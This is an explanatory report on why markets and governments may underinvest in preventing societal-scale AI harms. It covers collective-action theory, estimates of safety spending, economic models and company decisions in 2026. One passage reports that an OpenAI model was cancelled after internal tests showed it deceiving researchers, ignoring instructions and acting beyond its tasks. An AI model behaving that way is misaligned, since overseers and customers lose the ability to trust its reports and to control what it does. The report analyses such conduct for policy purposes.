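# Market and political incentives for addressing societal-scale harms from AI

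## What counts as a societal-scale harm, and why might nobody pay to prevent it?

A small number of companies build the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, answer medical questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. They sell access to customers, and much of what can go wrong with the product is between the developer and the customer.

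A societal-scale harm is damage that spreads over a whole society, or the world, and falls mostly on people who neither made nor bought the AI system. Economists have long studied this kind of damage in air pollution and overfishing, and they have found that the party best placed to prevent it often has too little reason to pay to do so. Much of the argument over AI policy is about how far this finding applies to AI.

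### Who bears the harm

Misuse of an AI model harms people who neither built it nor paid for it. When a criminal group uses a model to break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer still collects its fee and the group gets what it wanted, while patients and other members of the public are harmed. Companies do sometimes pay for protection that few customers would have asked for. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

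Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The developer's owners and staff would suffer along with everyone else in such a catastrophe, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk and would receive a large share of the profit if all went well.

Mass job loss would fall on workers, most of whom did not choose the AI product. Their employers chose it, and they gain from the same change that costs the workers their pay. Economists disagree about how large the effect will be. The evidence available to Bengio and colleagues by late 2025 showed no effect on total employment, though demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Unlike a pandemic, this harm would also come with a benefit, cheaper goods and services.

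The party that could prevent concentration of power is the one that gains from it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists disproportionate power for the people and companies with the best AI as one of the side effects of development. But no one clearly gains from the erosion of shared information. Fabricated or subtly wrong material reaches even people who have never opened a chatbot, and each item does so little damage that hardly anyone would complain.

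*TASRA* (2023) classifies societal-scale risks from AI using a decision tree. The first branch depends on whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, created the system and is therefore primarily accountable for it. If no such group did, the taxonomy classifies the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". Separate branches further down cover the use of AI as a weapon by criminals and by states.

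By contrast, a customer who files a wrong tax return on a chatbot's advice, or finds that its code does not run, can cancel the subscription, warn others and perhaps sue, so the seller loses money when its product does harm. This incentive is far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as before on standard tests. A flattered customer may not notice such errors, but could in principle find out and leave. Someone whose water supply fails after a cyberattack may not be a customer of the AI company at all, and so cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

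### Externalities, public goods and free riders

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A paper mill that empties its waste into a river saves money for itself and its customers, while the fishermen downstream lose their catch. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI software that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. The person in the picture suffers psychological and social harm but has no part in the deal between the software's maker and its user.

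A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A levee that protects a valley from floods is an example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, contrasts public goods with goods that meet only one of these conditions. A satellite network can serve one more user without reducing service for the rest, but its owner can shut people out. Ocean fish stocks are open to everyone, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others.

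Suppose the levee costs $1 million and would save the valley's 1,000 households $10 million in flood damage. If every household pays $1,000, each comes out $9,000 ahead. But one household's $1,000 buys only a thousandth of the levee, which is worth $10,000 to the valley and $10 to that household. Each household therefore does better to keep its money and rely on whatever its neighbours build. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. If all 1,000 households free ride, nobody builds the levee and each loses $10,000 to the flood. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

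The same arithmetic applies to a developer. Imagine that a company could spend $10 million on testing and so reduce the expected damage to the world by $1 billion, and that half of one per cent of that damage would land on the company itself, through lost business and lawsuits. The testing returns a hundredfold to the world. The company saves $5 million for its $10 million, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will not approve it. (The figures are invented.)

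### Why large groups stay unorganised

The people who stand to lose could, in theory, band together and pay for prevention or demand it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard reason to doubt that they will. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that even rational people who agree on a goal will not act together to achieve it unless their group is small, or something compels or separately rewards them. Political scientists of the time had commonly assumed that groups would act on a shared interest much as one person acts on a private interest.

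A member of a group gains by paying for a good alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the good's value to the whole group, *C* is its cost, and *F* is the fraction of the benefit that goes to that member. If five equal landowners held the valley instead of the 1,000 households, each one's share of the $10 million benefit would be $2 million, so any of them would build the $1 million levee without help. With 1,000 households, no one has more than $10,000 at stake, so no household would build the levee alone.

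Even the small group builds too little. A landowner who gets a fifth of the benefit stops spending when another dollar would save him only a dollar, even though it would save the valley five. The member with the most to lose tends to pay while the rest don't, which Olson described as a tendency for the small to "exploit" the great. Olson credited the philosopher David Hume with an early version of the point about group size. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

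Olson argued that large groups manage to organise by giving people a separate reason to join, which he called a selective incentive. Unions could make membership a condition of a job. American doctors joined their medical association partly for benefits that only members could get, and its political power was a by-product. Businesses seldom need such incentives, because most industries contain few firms. Of the 421 metal-products trade associations Olson cites, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A small industry can therefore win a tariff or a tax loophole at the expense of millions of consumers, because each of them loses too little to fight it.

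AI fits the pattern closely. A handful of frontier developers each have a lot at stake in any rule that would bind them, while a societal-scale harm would affect millions or billions of people. Olson's argument applies to those people even though a catastrophe could kill them, because it depends on how much one person's contribution changes the outcome, which for nearly everyone is close to nothing.

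But Olson limited the theory in ways that matter for what citizens can do about AI. A single industry has the advantage on questions that concern it and few others, but on issues that divide a whole nation, Olson thought, business faces other organised groups and often loses. Voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing whether it is worthwhile, so a group that will never fund a lobby can still swing an election. Olson also judged the theory not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious organisations, whose members act for reasons other than their own gain. The same may be true of campaigners who want to protect strangers or future generations.

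A harm can be prevented without everyone who benefits paying for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a subgroup, perhaps far smaller than the whole, whose members would gain from a shared good even if they alone bore its cost. These members still face a collective action problem of their own, and they cannot punish free riders by withholding the good without hurting themselves. A few rich countries, or the two or three largest AI companies, might form such a subgroup.

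### Safety as a global public good

Reducing the risk of a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good, because no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's safety takes nothing from another's. Johnson (2024), in *For the Good of the Globe*, makes this case for catastrophic biological risks, including engineered pathogens, and explains why self-interested states neglect them. If other states contribute, a state can benefit without paying. If they don't, its own contribution may achieve nothing. Paying makes sense mainly when each contribution brings a large extra benefit, or when one more contributor would make the effort succeed. The treaty that bans biological weapons has 185 member states and, by Johnson's account, a staff of four.

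Blomquist and colleagues trace the same claim about AI through several 2024 documents, including a statement from scientists meeting in Venice and the report of a United Nations advisory body. They argue briefly that a company that makes AI safer pays for the work itself but cannot capture most of the benefit.

How hard it is to supply such a good depends on how states' contributions combine. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods on this basis. Some depend on the total effort of all states. Slowing climate change is the usual example, and Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, points out that it can succeed without Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to matter. Others depend on whichever state contributes least. Polio, for example, remains a threat everywhere if it survives in one country. The last kind are goods that a single capable state can provide for everyone,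 such as a missile system to deflect an asteroid.

AI safety contains goods of each type. A new method for keeping AI systems under control needs only one inventor, and Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in verification in this category. But every developer has to use the method, because a single one that leaves it out can expose everyone. Johnson's example from biology is screening mail-order DNA, which fails if one country lets a dangerous order through. The quality of shared information is more like the climate, because every producer of text and images either adds a little to the damage or avoids adding to it.

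When protection depends on everyone's total effort, a careful company that doubles its safety investment (the money, computing power or staff time it uses, or the delay it accepts, to reduce harm) helps in proportion, but the same increase may achieve nothing when protection depends on the least careful participant, unless it raises that participant's standard. Free riding loses its appeal in this second case, because a participant that drops out when all the others have done their part destroys its own protection too. Such efforts fail when a participant lacks the means to do its part, does not believe in the danger, or doubts that the others will do theirs.

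The label "global public good" has critics. Blomquist and colleagues themselves worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility excuses the few companies and states that build frontier models. They add that safety research often makes systems more capable, which gives rival states a reason not to share it. *Global public goods and the global health agenda* (Smith and MacKellar, 2007) warned that people might apply the term to almost anything that promotes development. Anomaly criticizes Barrett for stretching the term in a similar way, and asks for a distinction between outcomes that everybody wants and outcomes that some moral theory recommends.

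Harms from AI differ in whether everyone would benefit from preventing them. Practically everyone wants to avoid an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so preventing these is a public good in the full sense. Preventing a concentration of power does not qualify, because the people who would have held that power lose out. Similarly, an employer may welcome automation that its staff fear. Better coordination alone will not settle these conflicts over who gets what.

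### Diffuse, delayed and hard to trace

Bengio and colleagues treat the problem as a market failure. They write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. When a harm is diffuse, no single victim has enough reason to act. A delayed harm arrives after the sale, and perhaps after the managers responsible have left. If nobody can trace a harm, a court cannot order anyone to pay for it, and with AI the responsibility may lie with the developer of the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it or the user. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes a stronger claim from earlier legal literature, that finding the cause becomes virtually impossible when many networked systems interact, and that there may be no single cause.

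Competition further weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see a similar trade-off between countries. In this passage, though, they argue from incentives and don't estimate how far spending on prevention falls short. Without data on what developers and governments actually spend, we can't tell from the theory whether the gap is small or enormous.

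The remaining questions are whether markets will pay for prevention, whether governments will pay or make companies pay, and whether organised citizens and employees can change what companies and governments do. Customers, insurers and courts can each push part of the cost of harm back on to a developer, although a judgment-proof company, one unable to pay for all the harm it might cause, has less to fear from a lawsuit. Hume thought government could solve the problem of the thousand neighbours and their meadow, since it can tax and compel. But Olson argued in a 1971 appendix that a government has reason to ignore benefits that spill over its borders, and most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live outside any one country. As for organised action, the theory predicts that most citizens and employees will leave the work to somebody else.

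## How much is spent on prevention, and how much would be enough?

No agreed total exists for spending on AI safety. Governments report budgets and foundations report grants, but frontier developers, who probably spend the most, report very little. The best single figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). About 12% went to AI systems doing research largely by themselves.

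### What developers spend

Anthropic did not give a dollar figure for that 6%, but other figures allow a rough estimate. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of the year. The rest went to research, free users and the company's internal use. If research made up 50% to 75% of the third-quarter total, safety compute cost roughly $300 million to $450 million that quarter. That is about 2% to 3% of the quarter's revenue, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports as $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

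The estimate is fragile because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter, and Gan notes that the share itself depends on best-effort labels for that week. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of delay, which can be the most expensive form of safety investment. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it has held back releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep up, and the resulting lost sales do not appear in any safety budget.

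Other developers have published nothing as specific. In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions, over four years. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to You. If its stock of chips grew as fast, 20% of the 2023 stock would be less than 1% of what the company had three years later. Less than a year after making the promise, OpenAI disbanded the team that was to use the compute.

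Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publicly report how they divide their compute, and says that outside evaluators working inside Anthropic will monitor the figures. If other developers did the same, it would at least be possible to compare companies.

### Public money, grants and the cost of data centres

Public budgets are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $90 million) in 2025. Anthropic now spends more than that on compute in a day. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute's American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

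Among private donors, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has long been the largest funder of AI safety research. In early 2025 it set aside about $40 million for one round of technical grants, and said it would spend more if it received enough good applications. That October, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced $25 billion for medical research and what it calls AI resilience, but gave no timetable and did not say how it would divide the money between them. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its funding for AI resilience depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

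Spending on AI development is far larger than spending on prevention. Developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These OpenAI figures come from a leaked financial statement cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

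A total of the safety figures would mean little because they measure different things. A budget covers one year, a pledge may take decades to pay out, and a share of compute is machine time that has to be converted into dollars. The figures also include work on harms that are not societal in scale. For example, a safety team may work on stopping a model from giving customers bad medical advice, which the company would want to do anyway.

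The hardest problem in measuring safety spending is that much safety work also improves the product. Training a model to do what its user intended makes it less likely to cause damage and more pleasant to use. A company can report a large share of spending on safety if it counts all such training, or almost none if it counts only work with no commercial use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, including the user, model and data involved, and use common rules to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. The paper argues that companies with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra audits could hold the error to about 6%.

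A simulation in Gan's paper suggests that the overlap between safety and capabilities research matters more than most other unknowns. In the model, a regulator must decide how to divide compute before learning how safety research works. When safety research did nothing for capabilities, this lack of knowledge raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main comparison. When safety research also sped up capabilities, the increase was as much as 5.9 points.

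### Underfunded compared with what?

People who call AI safety underfunded often have a target share of spending in mind. In 2024, a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is less than a fifth of that share, though compute is only part of a research budget. The share a company spends on safety shows its priorities, but not whether it spends enough. That depends on how serious the danger is, so a third could be wasteful or far too little.

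Economists prefer to compare the cost of prevention with the harm it averts. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for the worst case, in which AI kills everyone. The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a measure such as a new road-safety rule is worth its cost. US agencies set it at about $10 million. It measures the value of reducing small risks across many people, not the worth of a particular person. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, one of them will die on average, so removing the risk for all 100 is worth $10 million, or $100,000 each.

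By the US government's figure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. US GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so avoiding that risk for everyone is worth more than a year of the country's output. The $100,000 is a single sum that protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, which Jones estimates would come to 5 to 10% of income a year.

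The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough precedent. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed at home and closed businesses. This shows that a rich country will accept a large loss of income to avoid a risk of this size, though Jones does not claim that the amount was right.

### From a price to a budget

The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to be rid of the whole risk. How much a society should actually spend depends on what the money achieves, and for this Jones builds a small model. One representative person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on prevention and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

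*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

The first term is the satisfaction from consumption now. In the second, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises, *V* is the value of the life that follows if extinction is avoided, and *β* discounts that value because it comes later. Spending should rise until the enjoyment lost by spending the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys.

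The answer then depends on how fast *δ* falls. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and spending a second year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part that was left. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that people care about themselves but give no weight to future generations.

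Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Recommended spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
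| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective prevention can lower the best budget in the model. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the recommended budget is smaller than in the baseline, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk. The best budget is zero if the starting risk is 0.1%, or if prevention is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

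Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including starting risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

### The sum does not quite add up

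These answers may be too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 in total. It would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 under the $10 million rule, or roughly a quarter of the cost.

The problem is that the equations in the March 2025 draft count ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of lost consumption. The opening calculation avoids this problem because it spreads the $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% budget is then right for a starting risk of 10%, and the 8.3% budget for a risk of 5%. For a 1% risk, with the other assumptions unchanged, the best budget is zero, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and remove a quarter of a percentage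 point of risk, which is worth $25,000.

Heavy spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger, or the tools for reducing it are better, than the baseline assumes. Many AI researchers think the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If those estimates and the model's assumptions about how effectively spending reduces risk are right, the optimal amount to spend is still between 8 and 16% of GDP.

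The $10 million rule gives a more useful test than the model for people who think the risk is closer to 1%. A programme that costs $100 per American, or about $34 billion, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of death by 1 in 100,000, which is a thousandth of a 1% risk. The model's baseline implies that $100 a head would achieve about half that reduction, but it assumes that the first dollars spent reduce risk hardly more than later ones. This is seldom true of research, because funders can pick the most promising projects first. The public budgets described above come to well under $1 per American, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify them.

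The test also counts only American lives, though a method that keeps AI under control would protect eight billion people.

### Smaller risks, weaker tools and other yardsticks

The most direct objection is that the risk may be far below 1%. The survey shows what researchers believe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that even very low estimates justify spending large sums, and they call the present underinvestment "colossal". They compare a risky transformative AI with one certain to turn out well but that costs society a fixed share of its consumption every year, forever. They find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption for the safe AI even at the bottom of the range of expert opinion, which they associate with the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

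That conclusion goes too far. The result shows that safety would be worth a great deal if money could buy it, but the 10% is a price for removing all the risk, and complete safety isn't available at any price. In the baseline, AI also raises economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future people could lose enormously valuable.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains a 2002 result from computer security, in which Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on prevention. It should often spend much less, because the last weaknesses cost the most to fix. If spending could remove half of a 1% risk, it would prevent an expected loss of $50,000 a person. The 37% limit would then cap spending at about $18,500 a person, or roughly 2% of GDP a year for ten years, however good the research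 is. This is far below the recommended 15.8%, but it is still hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the United States.

Few people can do safety research today, so a sudden large increase in funding might mostly raise their salaries. Open Philanthropy offered to spend more than $40 million if it received enough good applications, which suggests that a shortage of good proposals, as well as of money, can hold the field back. Extra compute may be easier to use than extra money, because a developer can move chips from one team to another in a day. In Gan's simulation, raising safety research from 5% to about 15% of a developer's compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, and doing more of the work early lowers it to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, the same increase with more of the work done early lowers it to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how productive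 safety research is, which Gan fitted to forecasters' judgments rather than to measured results. No experiment has yet established how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk.

Spending on capability research is a better yardstick for safety spending than the usual comparison with data centres, because capability research uses the same staff and chips as safety research and creates the hazards that safety research has to deal with. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* estimates that the richest frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so much of the spending on data centres has little to do with the most dangerous systems. Buildings and research programmes also have different costs, so a large gap between them doesn't show that safety research is underfunded. A fire alarm that costs a thousandth as much as the hotel around it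 may be adequate. Spending on data centres does show that the industry could afford to spend more on safety. One per cent of Anthropic's compute commitments would fund the UK institute at its 2025 budget for almost 90 years.

None of these calculations depends on placing a special value on the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including those from AI. Developers would receive little of the benefit of prevention themselves. Jones describes the externalities as "huge" and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

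## Which harms do AI companies profit from preventing?

AI companies profit from preventing the harms their customers would notice. A business that puts a chatbot on its website loses money when the chatbot promises a refund the business doesn't offer, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. AI companies also profit from making models obedient, because few businesses will let even a clever model handle their email or accounts if they can't predict what it will do.

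Large business buyers are well placed to insist on models that are secure and behave well. Anthropic reported in 2026 that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. A buyer of that size can test a model before signing, ask for evidence that it is secure, and take the contract elsewhere if it misbehaves.

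### How much safety the market buys

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the extent of this incentive. In the model, a developer sells access to its language model to several firms that compete for the same consumers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this damages the agency's reputation but does not directly harm the developer.

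The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each client then bargains with the provider over the access fee and decides how much further safety training on its own data to pay for. Finally, the clients decide how much to sell. The provider and clients all maximise profit and foresee the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step.

A client's cost of producing one unit of its product is

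*a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *n* is the amount of safety data behind the client's version of the model. The cost that would remain after perfect safety training is *a*. The second part is the cost of avoidable accidents, which equals *b* when *n* is 1, the level that a model has before any extra training. The exponent *β* sets how quickly data reduces that cost. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves it. Tsoy takes this shape from research on how a model's errors decline as its training data grows.

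Two more symbols complete the client's decision. *A* is the profit a client loses when its production cost rises by one unit, and *λ* is the price of a unit of safety data. The client wants the smallest possible total of accident losses and data costs, *bA*/*n*^β + *λn*. It reaches this when the last unit of data saves exactly what it costs, which happens at

*n* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

Suppose *β* is 1 and *bA*/*λ* is 100. The best *n* is the square root of 100, or 10. If a unit of data costs $1, the data costs $10 and accidents cost $10, for a total of $20. With 5 units, the data would cost $5 and accidents $20, for a total of $25. The 10 units include whatever the provider has already supplied, so if the provider's training is worth 4 units to this client, the client buys 6.

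If only a quarter of the harm falls on the client and the rest on the public, the client acts as if *bA*/*λ* were 25 and stops at 5 units. This minimizes its own costs, but the accidents do $20 of damage in all, twice as much as before. If data reduced accidents more slowly, with *β* at one half, investment would fall further, to about 40% of its earlier level. If only a hundredth of the harm fell on the client, the formula would give 1, so the client would buy no safety data and the public would bear nearly all of the $100 of damage. Most societal-scale harms are closer to this last case than to the first.

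### Why competition helps with some harms

In Tsoy's model, competition among the clients makes them spend more on safety. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and sells more holidays, taking some of those sales from its rivals. The agency profits from the sales it takes, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. Each client therefore invests more than the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five clients, very similar products (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and *β* at 1, each client invests about 1.9 times that level under Tsoy's formulas.

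This effect is limited because adding more clients also divides the market into smaller shares, and a client that sells less has less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider is more likely to invest too little, because its training makes every client's product safer but its fees recover only part of the gain. Suppose the provider keeps half of what each client gains, charges by subscription, and must collect four times as much data to make its training twice as useful to clients. It will then collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The clients would willingly pay for more together, but each negotiates alone. As long as they still buy their own data, they make up the shortfall at greater expense. The finished product is less safe only if the provider should have supplied more than the clients would buy for themselves.

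Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower fees without changing these levels of investment. If clients instead used a free, downloadable model, total investment would generally be lower because no provider would invest on behalf of them all.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, fairly small errors such as offensive language and unqualified advice, which clients notice and which cost them money. A travel agency has no reason to pay extra for an AI that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI less useful. That assumption is reasonable for training that prevents wrong advice about bookings, but a safeguard against biological weapons can also block a paying customer, such as a biologist with a legitimate question.

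### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A regulator that sets a minimum standard to correct the shortfall can make it worse, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the paper's model, a developer brings a general-purpose system to some level of safety, and a specialist company then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Buyers pay more for a safer product. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue before either invests.

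In a simple version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can leave all the work to the specialist, which still makes a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and weaker minimums in that range lower it more, by almost a quarter at the bottom.

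A rule that binds both companies can help everyone. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a voluntary agreement, because the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

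In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard never lowers investment, though a very strict one can reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters as well. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it earns less if it has skimped, whereas the developer in the other model secures its share before investing. Real contracts could follow either pattern, and neither model is supported by data. Both also assume that somebody in the market pays for safety, so they are of little use for understanding harms to outsiders.

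### What companies gave up in 2026

The theory predicts that companies will work hard to fix faults that buyers notice and much less hard to reduce dangers to everyone else. Several decisions in 2026 allow a rough test of this, although profit, conviction and fear of regulation often lead companies to the same decision.

In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

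This is the best example of a company acting from conviction, though the sacrifice was modest. Anthropic limited its sales even though security companies and other customers would pay for a model skilled at finding a way into computer systems, and many victims of an attack would have had no contract with Anthropic. But about two months later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, for general use. The restriction also advertised how capable the model was and introduced it to organisations with large budgets. Anthropic had selfish reasons for caution too, because a major attack traced to Claude would have damaged its reputation and invited regulation. Those reasons are stronger for a cyberattack than for most societal-scale harms, because the damage can appear within days and some of it would fall on Anthropic's own customers.

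OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to explain by profit. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and its main selling point was to be better work without human help. These faults would have undermined that selling point, because a customer who gives such a model access to company files is the first to suffer when it exceeds its permissions.

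OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling the release. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's safety staff may still have acted out of conviction, and public alarm about AI was high at the time. But we can't infer from this case what OpenAI would do with an obedient, popular model that was dangerous only to third parties.

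### What investors reward

Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said, as reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). He mentioned the work needed on safety and alignment, and said he was happy to do it as a private company. Days before, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI developers were moving irresponsibly fast.

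Safety is at best part of the reason OpenAI is delaying its IPO. In June, the company was already considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the fears are valid but wonders whether the industry finds it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Postponing a listing also doesn't make any model safer. It spares the company some pressure from public shareholders, who might object to costly delays, but OpenAI's private investors have already put in more than $180 billion and expect a return.

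Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, beating the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Two months earlier, Coxon had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If that warning reduced demand for the shares, the effect was too small to prevent a record sale.

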